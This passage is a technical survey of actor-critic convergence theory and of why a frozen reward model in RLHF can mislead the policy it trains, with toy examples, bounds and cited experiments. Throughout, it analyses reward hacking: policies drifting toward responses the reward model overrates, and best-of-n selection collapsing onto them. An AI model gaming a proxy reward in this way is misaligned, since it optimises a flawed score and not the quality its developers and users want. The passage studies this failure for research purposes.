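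The theorem also requires every policy to give every action some probability, and the system to return to the reference state at a rate that doesn't fall toward zero as the policy changes. Konda and Tsitsiklis call the general form of this requirement one of their most restrictive assumptions. It is less of a concern for text generation, where each response ends and a new prompt begins.

### The critic has to be right only where the actor can move

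A policy with a thousand parameters may act in a world with billions of states. A critic with a few thousand weights cannot represent $Q_\theta$ exactly in such a world, but it doesn't need to. In the gradient formula, $Q_\theta$ appears only in products with the components of $\psi_\theta$. Any error that averages to zero against all of those components has no effect:

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu_\theta(s,a)\,\big(Q_\theta(s,a)-\hat Q(s,a)\big)\,\psi_\theta(s,a)=0.$$

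A least-squares fit produces exactly such errors if the critic's features include the components of $\psi_\theta$. Such features are called compatible. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999) reached the same idea independently in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. The weights $\mu_\theta$ in the formula come from the current policy, so the critic must be fitted to what the actor does now.

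In the three-response example, the base policy answers "plain", "good" and "odd" with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and −2. The actor has a single parameter, $t$, which multiplies the odds of "good" against "plain" by $t$ and those of "odd" against "plain" by $t^2$. The compatible critic also has a single parameter, a slope. It scores "plain" at 0, "good" at the slope and "odd" at twice the slope. Fitted to exact true rewards under the base policy, the slope is 0.76, so the critic gives "odd" a score of 1.51 when its true reward is −2. The gradient is still exactly right, because a small increase in $t$ adds much more "good" than "odd".

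| Dial $t$ | plain | good | odd | True reward | Refitted slope | Frozen slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 3.56 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −1.36 | 0.76 |
| 39 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | −0.49 | −2.60 | 0.76 |

When the critic is continually refitted, the actor turns the dial up until the slope reaches zero, and stops at the highest true reward the dial allows. When the critic is frozen at its initial slope, the slope never reaches zero, so the actor keeps turning the dial up until it always answers "odd". This happens even though the frozen critic learned from perfect labels and ranks 96% of the base policy's distinct pairs correctly.

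A more flexible actor needs a more accurate critic. If the actor has one parameter per response, it can shift probability between any two responses, so a compatible critic must correctly estimate the difference in reward between every pair.

### What the theorem concludes

With $\lambda=1$ and the other conditions in place, Konda and Tsitsiklis prove that, with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{k\to\infty}\,\lVert\nabla J(\theta_k)\rVert=0.$$

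With $\lambda$ below 1, the critic learns partly from its own predictions, which biases the gradient. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is then a $\lambda$ close enough to 1 that the limit is below $\varepsilon$. This means the actor repeatedly comes within $\varepsilon$ of a stationary point of the true average reward, or arbitrarily close when $\lambda = 1$. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the parameters converge or that the policy is optimal. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) calls convergence to a stationary point the "folklore guarantee" for this family of methods and notes that it leaves open whether and how fast they reach a global optimum.

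Even the worst possible policy can be stationary. If the actor in the three-response example has one parameter per response, the gradient of the true reward has the components $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-J)$. All three go to zero as the policy approaches always answering "odd", so the worst possible policy satisfies the conclusion of the theorem. Ordinary actor-critic learning is protected by the direction of its steps. In the proof for $\lambda=1$, the true average reward rises over each long stretch of training in which the gradient isn't small, apart from errors that fade away. This increase depends on the critic following the true reward.

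### The price of a moving actor

Konda and Tsitsiklis describe what happens in the limit. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*, worked out what happens after $t$ steps. Their actor's step size shrinks like $1/t^{\sigma}$ and their critic's like $1/t^{\nu}$, with $0<\nu<\sigma<1$. The critic is a linear estimate of the value function. The result is

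$$\min_{k\le t}\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla J(\theta_k)\rVert^2=O(\epsilon_{\text{app}})+O\Big(\frac{1}{t^{1-\sigma}}\Big)+O\Big(\frac{\log t}{t^{\nu}}\Big)+O\Big(\frac{1}{t^{2(\sigma-\nu)}}\Big).$$

The term $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ is the error that remains even with the critic's best available weights, and it never shrinks. The $1/t^{1-\sigma}$ term reflects the actor's limited progress, and the $\log t/t^{\nu}$ term comes from sampling noise.

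The last term is the error caused by actor drift. Each actor step moves the critic's ideal weights by at most a constant times the actor's step size, so the critic lags, as in the one-number model, by an amount proportional to the ratio of the two step sizes, $t^{-(\sigma-\nu)}$. Squaring this lag gives the term in the bound. Slowing the actor (a larger $\sigma$) reduces the drift but also delays the actor's progress. The best compromise in this bound is $\sigma=3/5$ and $\nu=2/5$, which makes all three shrinking terms fall at about $t^{-2/5}$. Shrinking them tenfold then takes roughly 316 times as many samples.

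Wu and colleagues drop the requirement for compatible features and accept an approximation error, $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$, in exchange. But they assume that a single $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ bounds the critic's error for every policy the actor might adopt, measured on the states that policy visits. A reward model's 72% accuracy on the base policy's outputs doesn't bound its error on the outputs of the policies the actor learns later.

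The vanishing ratio of step sizes is sufficient for convergence but not always necessary. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Finite-Time Analysis of Actor-Critic Methods with Deep Neural Network Approximation* that practitioners rarely slow the actor down this way. They analyze deep networks whose actor and critic step sizes stay in a fixed proportion, and prove that the average squared gradient falls at about $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, again down to an approximation error. On a simulated pendulum, the measured exponent was −0.51 against the predicted −0.5. Their proof needs several assumptions about the network and about exploration, and their critic learns from the current policy's data at every step. So the critic has to keep learning to bound the drift, but it need not learn infinitely faster than the actor.

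### A slow critic can work too

If the critic doesn't have to learn much faster than the actor, perhaps it can learn much more slowly. A frozen critic is the extreme case, and a theorem about slow critics makes the idea worth examining.

Two classic methods compute the best policy when the rules of the environment are known. Policy iteration works out the values of the current policy in full, switches to the best action under those values, and repeats. Value iteration never evaluates any policy in full. It keeps one table of values and repeatedly applies

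$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

A fast critic with a slow actor imitates policy iteration. Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022), in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, reversed the speeds and showed that the result imitates value iteration. Because the table of values hardly moves, the actor has time to concentrate on the action with the highest reward plus discounted next value. The critic then takes a small step toward the value of that action. Written for rewards, the updates are

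$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\eta^{\text{c}}\big[r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\big],\qquad \theta(s,a)\leftarrow\theta(s,a)+\eta^{\text{a}}\big[r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\big].$$

The method converges with probability 1 to values within any chosen tolerance of the best possible, if the limit on the size of the actor's parameters is high enough. This result is stronger than convergence to a stationary point, but it applies to an easier setting, in which the critic has a separate entry for every state, the actor has a separate parameter for every state and action, and all of them receive updates at a steady rate forever.

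*Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2024) extends the method to critics built from features. With these critics, the method is guaranteed only to converge to a local maximum of a perturbed objective, whose gradient is that of the average reward plus an error from the critic's approximation. In tests on three small control problems, the reversed order achieved the highest average reward by small margins.

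None of this extends to a critic that has stopped. One of the step-size schedules that Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest gives the critic $1/(n+1)$ at its $n$-th update. These steps become tiny, but their sum still grows without limit. In a smooth approximation of value iteration, critic steps that add up to $S$ shrink the initial error to at most $e^{-(1-\gamma)S}$ of its size. With $\gamma=0.99$, a total of 100 leaves up to 37% of the error, and a total of zero may leave all of it. (Steps of $1/(n+1)$ need about $10^{43}$ updates to add up to 100, so the guarantee is not a practical timetable.)

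The true reward $r$ also appears in both updates. Even if this critic were frozen, the actor would still respond to the real reward of its next action and would rely on the frozen table only for what comes afterward. When a whole response counts as one action, nothing comes afterward, so the actor would learn from the true reward alone. A frozen reward model instead replaces the true reward, the one quantity that the critic-actor method always observes directly.

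### Testing the argument premise by premise

The argument that training against a reward model is safe because actor-critic training converges treats the reward model as the critic in these theorems. PPO, the usual training algorithm, also has a second critic, a value function that keeps learning. The two critics differ greatly in how well they meet the theorems' four most important premises.

| Premise | PPO's value function | Frozen reward model |
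|---|---|---|
| Learns from the current policy's data | Yes | No |
| Learning targets contain the true reward | No, they contain the reward model's score | Only indirectly, through comparisons collected earlier |
| Step sizes have an infinite sum | Yes, if training continued at a constant rate | No, the sum is zero |
| Features fit the actor | Approximately | Perhaps, but the fit is to older data |

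**Current data.** The dial example violates only this premise, since its labels were perfect and its features compatible. It does exaggerate how limited a critic is. With a single weight, its critic could not have scored all three responses correctly, whereas a large reward model probably could. The usual problem for a large model is missing comparisons.

A reward model that was correct on every possible response would never need refitting, whereas a value function's target moves with the policy. *Scaling Effects and Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Actor Critic Algorithms* (2026) gives a continuous-time equation for the error of the value function, or critic. The error changes through learning terms, all multiplied by the critic's learning rate, and through changes in the policy's true value. If the learning rate is zero, only the changes in true value remain, so a frozen value function's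 error accumulates all of those changes from the time it was frozen.

Broad data can partly replace current data in the method of Bhatnagar and colleagues, because states may be drawn from any fixed distribution that reaches all of them often enough. This is realistic for a game with a thousand states, but a prompt has far too many possible responses to cover this way.

**True rewards.** In the classic algorithms, overestimates correct themselves. Suppose a critic keeps a separate score for each response and gives "odd" a 4. The actor tries "odd" and receives −2. If each try moves the score a tenth of the way to the reward, the score falls below 1 after seven tries, and "good" then scores higher. The actor's preference for overrated actions is useful because it generates the data that correct the critic.

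With a frozen reward model, the actor tries "odd", the model returns 4, and nothing in the training loop corrects that score. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) makes the related point that a reward model's error is unknown during preference training and takes human feedback to find. Collecting new labels on the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model would partly restore this premise and the previous one, but would require more labeling and computation.

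A frozen reward model fails the condition that the critic's step sizes sum to infinity, which guarantees that the critic can recover from any starting point. A developer who freezes the critic is therefore assuming that its starting point was already good enough. A reward model that is refit a fixed number of times and then frozen also fails the condition, although several good refits may be enough in practice.

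**Matching features.** This condition is the most likely to hold for a frozen reward model. A reward model is usually a language model itself, often of similar size to the actor, so it may well be able to represent the distinctions that the actor can act on. But compatibility also depends on how the critic is fitted. Its errors have to cancel when weighted by the current policy's behavior, and the reward model's training weighted them by an earlier policy's behavior. $\psi_\theta$ also changes as the actor learns, so the compatible features of Konda and Tsitsiklis change too.

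For a single prompt, the damage from all these failures has a simple form. The true gradient and the gradient that the actor follows differ by

$$\nabla J(\pi,r)-\nabla J(\pi,\hat r)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-\hat r(y))\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

If no vector $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is longer than $B$, the difference is at most $B$ times the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the current policy's responses. In the original three-response example, where the proxy gives "odd" a score of 4, that error rises from 0.6 under the base policy to 3.8 once the policy answers "odd" 40% of the time.

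### What still converges

Freezing the reward model helps the optimizer. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls the reward model a "fixed proxy" that gives training a stationary objective, while the value function follows the return of the changing policy. If we replace $r$ with $\hat r$ throughout, PPO looks much like the system in the convergence theorems, with the value function as the critic.

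PPO only approximately fits the classic actor-critic convergence theorem. It reuses batches, clips updates and seldom lets its step sizes shrink as the theorem requires. A KL penalty also makes the reward depend on the policy, whereas the reward in the theorem is fixed. Even if a suitable theorem applied, it would guarantee convergence to a stationary point of the proxy objective whether the proxy was good or bad.

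Two recent convergence proofs don't require the actor's learned training signal to be accurate. *BoostAPR* (2026), which trains a language model to repair software, proves that PPO with two reward models converges to a stationary point. The proof's listed assumptions are that the policy is smooth and the rewards are bounded, and both can hold even if a reward model is wrong about everything. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) penalizes its actor using an estimate of how variable the returns are, and states explicitly that its two-timescale proof holds even if that estimate doesn't approach the true variance. The actor then converges to a stationary point of the objective that the estimate defines.

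How well the value function tracks its target in practice is a separate question. Some developers pretrain the critic. *T1* (2026), a system trained to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, keeps only the critic from a preliminary round of training, then updates it before the actor at every step of the main run. Tracking can still be poor. *TPPO* (2026) estimated true values by sampling continuations from several points in each response, then checked whether PPO's critic moved in the same direction as those estimates between neighboring points. It did so 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, no better than chance. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that PPO-style methods have fallen out of favor, partly because accurate value functions are hard to train at this scale, and proposes a way to keep the critic calibrated to the current actor.

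Better tracking would make training more efficient, but it wouldn't make the reward model more accurate. A value function that perfectly predicts the reward model's scores helps the actor find high-scoring responses sooner, including those the reward model scores too highly.

### When the reward model is simply the reward

A defender of the original argument can reply that the reward model is part of the environment, not the critic. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the standard pipeline as one in which the learned reward model serves as the reward function. On this view, the critic is the value function, which does keep learning, and freezing the reward model meets the theorem's requirement that the reward function stay fixed.

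The reply is mathematically correct. Treating the reward model as the reward is the right way to analyze whether training will be stable and how fast the proxy score will rise. The reply also settles the question of safety if the designers want only a high score, as when a researcher trains a policy directly on a gold reward model and counts the gold score as the true reward.

A frozen reward model also gives the actor the correct gradient when it differs from the true reward only by a constant for each prompt. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the gradient unchanged. The difference must be constant across all responses the actor might come to give, including those the base policy almost never gave.

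A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still lead the actor to a suboptimal policy. If the reward model in the earlier dial example scores "plain" and "good" correctly but gives "odd" −0.5 instead of −2, it still puts all three responses in the right order. But the proxy reward now peaks at a dial setting of 5.8 instead of 3.56, so the actor converges to a policy that answers "odd" about 11% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.50, below the achievable 0.54. The loss is small because the error is small, and the policy is still better than the base policy.

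Outside these cases, the reply does not change the gap between proxy and true reward. *Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* compares a reward model to a simulator. A robot's policy can converge perfectly in simulation and then fail in the real world, and reward hacking is the equivalent failure for a learned reward. When applied to the proxy, the convergence theorems concern how highly a policy scores and do not limit how much of that score is error.

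## How small critic errors become large policy errors

The critic's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much of a high proxy score is error. The same small error does more harm if it correlates with something the actor can easily change, if the actor relies on the critic at every step of a long task, or if the actor can search many responses for one the critic overrates.

### Errors the actor can act on

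Take a single prompt, and let $e(y)=\hat r(y)-r(y)$ be the amount by which the reward model overrates response $y$. This error changes the actor's gradient by the average of $e(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)$. Probabilities always add up to one, so $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses, which makes the change a covariance:

$$\nabla J(\pi,\hat r)-\nabla J(\pi,r)=\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(e(y),\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big).$$

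A covariance ignores constants, which is why overrating every response by 5 points does no harm.

Now suppose a reward model is exact except that it overrates responses with a closing summary by 0.1 points. Readers find the summaries slightly tedious, so adding one lowers a response's true reward by 0.05 points but raises its proxy reward by 0.05. Let $p$ be the share of responses with a summary, and let one of the actor's parameters be the log-odds of adding one. The gradient of the expected proxy reward with respect to that parameter is $0.05\,p(1-p)$. This is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so training increases $p$ until nearly every response ends with a summary. The 0.1-point error has reversed the actor's behavior, even though the earlier error of 5 points had no effect.

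If dropping the summaries had lowered true quality by 0.2 points, the actor would still have dropped them, but more slowly. Small critic errors therefore matter most for habits that barely affect true quality. Each of these habits lowers quality only slightly, but a language model has a great many of them.

The covariance also determines how quickly an error takes effect. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policies that choose among a finite set of responses. If the actor has one parameter per response, each parameter changes at the rate

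$$\pi(y)\,\Big(\hat r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]\Big),$$

which is the response's probability times its lead over the average score. In the three-response example, the base policy's average proxy score is 0.43. "Good" gets an upward push of $0.39\times 0.57=0.22$. "Odd" has a much bigger lead but gets only $0.01\times 3.57=0.04$, because it is so rare. This is why the policy improves before it collapses: once it answers "good" 97% of the time and "plain" 2%, only "odd" still scores above the average of 1.01.

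Shang and colleagues prove that errors on improbable responses have a negligible effect on the policy for a given length of training. But the maximum starting probability that their proof allows for these responses shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the result doesn't rule out a late collapse like this one.

Some reward errors even speed up training. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the mediocre response is much more common at the start, training on the true reward first teaches the policy to give that response almost every time. Progress then stalls, because gradients become tiny when a policy gives one response nearly all the probability. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 avoids this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response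 is rare enough at the start.

A similar effect appeared in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half credit for each could leave it satisfying only the easy one, while rewarding it only when it satisfied both could teach it both. This didn't happen with every pair of constraints.

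These results suggest that an accuracy test should ignore harmless mistakes. Shang and colleagues built such a test and used it to predict which of 13 reward models would most improve each of four small language models. They used another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The test's scores usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but their correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Knowing which kinds of error do harm has not yet led to a reliable way to choose a reward model.

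### A good teacher for one policy and a poor one for another

The proxy's whole gradient is also a covariance, between the score and $\nabla\log\pi(y)$. If the norm of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ never exceeds $B$, the norm of the gradient is at most $B$ times the standard deviation of the scores. So if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything a policy is likely to write, the gradient is close to zero, even if the reward model ranks all the responses correctly.

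*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this limits the speed of training. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the proxy.

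The variance also depends on the policy. For example, if A and B are both excellent responses, one reward model might give a high score only to A and another only to B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never B will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The opposite holds for a policy that sometimes writes B but almost never A. Razin and colleagues prove that the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large, even when both policies start with the same average true reward.

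The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on several reward models, again with a separate reward model as the true reward. One of the reward models ranked every pair correctly, but its scores were close together, with a variance of 0.11. The others ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly and had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Training on the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levels off sooner under a learned reward model and may fall.

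High variance isn't enough either. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to another. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward every time, but it was inaccurate, and little of that rise carried over to the true reward.

### Forecasting the effect of an edited reward model

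If covariance controls how a policy moves, it should be possible to predict how an edit to a reward model will change a policy before training begins. Let $f$ be a measurable feature of a response, such as its length or number of headings, and let $\Delta r$ be the new reward model's score minus the old one's. A small training step that multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of $\eta$ times its score changes the average of $f$ by about $\eta$ times the covariance of $f$ with the score. Replacing the old reward model with the new one therefore changes the outcome by

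$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f]\approx\kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\Delta r)\big],$$

where the covariance is taken within each prompt $x$ and then averaged. The number $\kappa$ reflects how much training takes place. Everything else comes from samples of the current policy, scored by both reward models.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this formula on a 1.7-billion-parameter policy in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They retrained copies of its reward model to score headings, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources higher or lower. They also retrained a placebo copy in the same way, with no intended change. They fixed their forecasts before carrying out 54 training runs from six starting policies.

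After 200 steps, the forecasts had the right direction in all 20 cases where they agreed across the starting policies. They explained 82% of the changes in headings, list markers and length. A more obvious method, which deletes a feature from a response and uses the drop in score to predict the policy's behavior, explained only 50%. Nearly all of the difference between the two methods came from length. Long responses tend to contain more headings, so a reward model edited to favor headings may also give higher scores to long responses, and the drop in score from deleting formatting doesn't capture this. For three real upgrades, in which a better reward model replaced the original, the covariance forecast explained 66% of the change using $\kappa$ from the earlier runs.

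The team excluded two of the eight edited reward models because response length grew out of control under them. The formula also forecasts the gap between proxy reward and a stronger "gold" reward only early in training. Over steps 20 to 30, it ranked the remaining six edits almost perfectly by their effect on this gap, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, meaning the order had largely reversed. The real upgrades kept their predicted order, so a reversal isn't inevitable.

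The covariance is measured on the policy's current responses, and training changes those responses. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues lowered the reward for formatting and measured the resulting incentive again at step 400. It had roughly doubled under one KL penalty and changed sign under a weaker one. A forecast that is right about the next 30 steps can therefore give a developer false confidence about the next 200.

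### How errors build up over a long task

When a task has many steps, the actor also needs estimates of future reward, and errors in those estimates can add up. The classic analysis is of approximate policy iteration, where the critic's value estimates are off by at most $\delta$ in any state. The actor compares actions by adding the true immediate reward to the discounted value estimate, so all the error is in the value function.

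Jiang, Lai and El Shar (2018), in *Approximate Policy Iteration*, derive the bound on the damage in a few steps:

1. An error of $\delta$ in the next state's value changes an action's score by at most $\gamma\delta$. The actor may overrate one action by that much and underrate the best one by the same amount, so a single choice loses at most $2\gamma\delta$.
2. The new policy can repeat this loss at every step. The discounted total is $2\gamma\delta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots)=2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$.
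3. Let $L_k$ be the largest gap, over all states, between the best possible value and the value of the policy in round $k$. An exact round of policy iteration would shrink this gap to at most $\gamma L_k$. With the critic's errors,
$$L_{k+1}\le\gamma L_k+\frac{2\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$
4. Over many rounds, the right-hand side drives the gap down to at most
$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}L_k\le\frac{2\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

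One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from repeating a bad choice at every step of the task. The other comes from repeating the whole procedure, because the loss from one round shrinks only by a factor of $\gamma$ in the next.

If the policy stops changing, the second factor disappears. The final policy is then the one the actor would choose again from the critic's estimate of that same policy. Under its true values, each of its choices is within $2\gamma\delta$ of the best, so its total loss is at most $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. (Approximate policy iteration may instead cycle among several policies, in which case only the weaker bound holds.)

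Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.1$. No value can exceed 100, so the critic is accurate to within a thousandth of the full range. The bound on the loss of a policy that has stopped changing is 19.8, about a fifth of the range. The general bound is 1,980, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 100.

*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) describes an example that reaches the bound, so the bound's size is not due to a crude proof. The example's states form a line. In every state but the first, the actor can either move one place toward the first state without penalty or stay and receive a penalty, and moving is always better. The penalties grow with distance from the first state, and they are set so that if the critic is $\delta$ too low in one state and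 $\delta$ too high in the next, it scores staying in the second state exactly as highly as moving. An actor that breaks the tie in favor of staying remains there forever. In the next round, the same pair of errors appears one place further from the first state, where the penalty is larger.

With $\delta=0.1$, the penalties in this example approach 19.8 per step, far outside the range of 0 to 1. If we scale the whole example down so that no penalty exceeds 1, a critic that is never wrong by more than about 0.005 can still lead the actor to a loss close to 100 after several hundred rounds. Values span a scale of 100 points, so the resulting policy is one of the worst available.

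Reaching this bound requires errors in exactly the wrong places, round after round. Bertsekas (2011) says in *Approximate policy iteration* that experiments usually show much smaller losses than the bound allows. One reason he gives is that adding the same number to every estimated value can make $\delta$ as large as we like without changing any of the actor's choices. Scherrer and Lesner show that, with the same computation, the actor can remove a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the bound by cycling through the policies from all the rounds, newest first, instead of keeping only the last one. This lowers the bound from 1,980 to 19.8.

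These bounds don't directly describe PPO, which doesn't choose tokens by maximizing its value function. They are more relevant to methods that use a critic of unfinished responses to decide what to write next. Suppose such a critic estimates, to within $\delta$, the best final score still reachable after each possible token, and the method picks the token with the highest estimate. Each choice can lower the best reachable score by up to $2\delta$, so a response of $H$ tokens can lose up to $2\delta H$. If final scores lie between 0 and 1, an error of 0.001 over 1,000 tokens gives a bound of 2, which is larger than the whole range.

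### One response, one choice

The usual frozen reward model scores a complete response, so there is only one choice to make and nothing builds up. Let $y^*$ be the truly best response and $\hat y$ the one with the highest proxy score. If the reward model is never wrong by more than $\delta$, then

$$r(y^*)\le\hat r(y^*)+\delta\le\hat r(\hat y)+\delta\le r(\hat y)+2\delta.$$

Scoring whole responses has the advantage that the loss is at most twice the largest error, however long the response is. With an error of 0.1, the actor loses at most 0.2, compared with the 19.8 and 1,980 above.

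But $\delta$ has to cover every response the actor could give. In the three-response example, it is 6 because of the one response that the base policy hardly ever gives, and the resulting bound of 12 is useless. The actual loss is 3. *Approximate dynamic programming* (2023), a set of lecture notes, says that the error constants in such bounds are generally unknown.

Testing cannot put a limit on the critic's largest error. Suppose a developer checks a million responses from the base policy and finds no large errors. By a standard statistical rule, the developer can then be 95% confident that the critic makes large errors on fewer than about 3 in a million of the base policy's responses. This is an excellent result for a user of the base policy, but the critic could still greatly overrate an enormous number of responses, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible responses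 of 100 tokens. A different policy might give those overrated responses all the time.

### Average errors and the policies that escape them

Since nobody can measure the largest error, theorists looked for bounds based on the average error. In *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, Munos (2003) points out that most learning methods minimize an average squared error, so a bound based on the maximum error has little practical use. In *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, Szepesvari and Munos call good accuracy over the whole state space unrealistic and unnecessary.

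An average error needs a conversion factor, because the critic's data and the policy's own behavior cover different states. This factor is called a concentrability coefficient. Start from some distribution of states and follow any sequence of policies for $m$ steps. Let $c(m)$ be the largest factor by which a state can become more likely than it is in the data. One common coefficient is the weighted average

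$$C=(1-\gamma)^2\sum_{m\ge1}m\,\gamma^{m-1}c(m).$$

The lecture notes by Jiang and colleagues give a bound of this kind for fitted value iteration, in which the critic repeatedly fits a function to sampled rewards and next-state values. With enough data and enough rounds, the final policy's root-mean-square loss is, with high probability, at most slightly more than

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{C}\;d.$$

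Here $d$ is the worst root-mean-square fitting error in any single round, measured on the data's distribution of states. The bound no longer depends on the maximum error, but it now depends on how far a policy could move away from the data.

Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári show in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* that $c(m)$ is more pessimistic than necessary. They replace the largest ratio with the square root of the average squared ratio, so a badly underrepresented state counts for less if it is also very rare in the data. In their example, the data evenly cover 1,000 states arranged in a line, while a policy drifts toward one end. The largest ratio approaches 1,000, but the new measure approaches only $\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or about 32. They also show that errors in early rounds fade exponentially, so extra data help more in later rounds.

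Concentrability stays small when the environment is noisy, because random transitions prevent any policy from reaching one particular state every time. Text generation has no such noise, so a policy can learn to produce one response with certainty. If the base policy gives that response with probability $10^{-50}$, the largest ratio of the learned policy's probability to the base policy's is $10^{50}$.

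For whole responses, the average squared ratio equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big|\le\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^2]}.$$

In the three-response example, the reward model's root-mean-square error under the base policy is 0.6. The policy that always answers "odd" has a chi-squared divergence of 99 from the base policy, so the bound is $10\times0.6=6$, which is exactly how much the reward model overrates that policy. For the policy that always answers "good", the bound is 0.96, but the actual error is zero.

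In general, a better algorithm can't prevent small critic errors from becoming larger policy errors. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) considers any method that improves responses using only the base policy and an imperfect reward model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error under the base policy. Suppose the method has to match any policy whose chi-squared divergence from the base policy, plus one, is at most $C^*$, where $C^*$ is at least 16. The paper proves that for some true reward consistent with that error, the method falls short of such a policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C^*}\,\varepsilon$. With $C^*=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the shortfall is at least 0.25.

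### Picking the winner

The errors so far have had some pattern, but even purely random errors mislead an actor that chooses among many responses, because the highest score tends to go to a response that the critic overrated by chance.

Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good and the reward model adds independent, normally distributed noise to each score. The highest-scoring response will look about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. The error is about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 responses, 2.5 with 100, and 4.9 with a million. Scoring that response again doesn't reveal the error, because a frozen reward model returns the same score for the same text.

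Usually the responses differ in quality too. If quality and noise are independent and normal with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, then a response that scores $s$ points above average has an expected true lead of

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\;s.$$

When the variances are equal, this gives the half point of true reward per point of proxy reward mentioned earlier. With both standard deviations equal to 1, the winner among 1,000 responses scores about 4.6 above average, split evenly between 2.3 points of quality and 2.3 of judge error. With a perfect judge, the winner would be 3.2 points better than average, so selecting with the noisy judge still achieves about 70% of the possible gain.

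Such noise inflates proxy scores but doesn't make the true reward fall. For that, error has to make up a growing share of the highest scores. This can happen when extreme errors are much more common than a normal distribution allows, or when the reward model overrates a particular kind of response. The three-response example is of the second kind. With best-of-$n$ sampling from the base policy, the results are:

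| Candidates $n$ | Chance that "odd" is among them | Average proxy reward of the winner | Average true reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 6% | 1.13 | 0.78 |
| 24 | 21% | 1.64 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 63% | 2.90 | −0.90 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 4.00 | −2.00 |

The critic's error is the same in every row. Using the reward model to choose among 6 candidates more than doubles the true reward, but using it to choose among 24 gives slightly less true reward than taking the first response drawn.

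Huang and colleagues prove that this method can fail in this way when $n$ is large, and they observed the failure on grade-school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose and then fell as $n$ grew. They also show that even with the best choice of $n$, the method can do worse than other methods. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute how much this second result matters in practice. They measure how often the chosen response beats one from the base policy, and by that standard the method is optimal if $n$ is well chosen. Unlike the measure Huang and colleagues use, this win rate doesn't count how bad a losing response is. Sriraman and Block still agree that a large $n$ leads to reward hacking.

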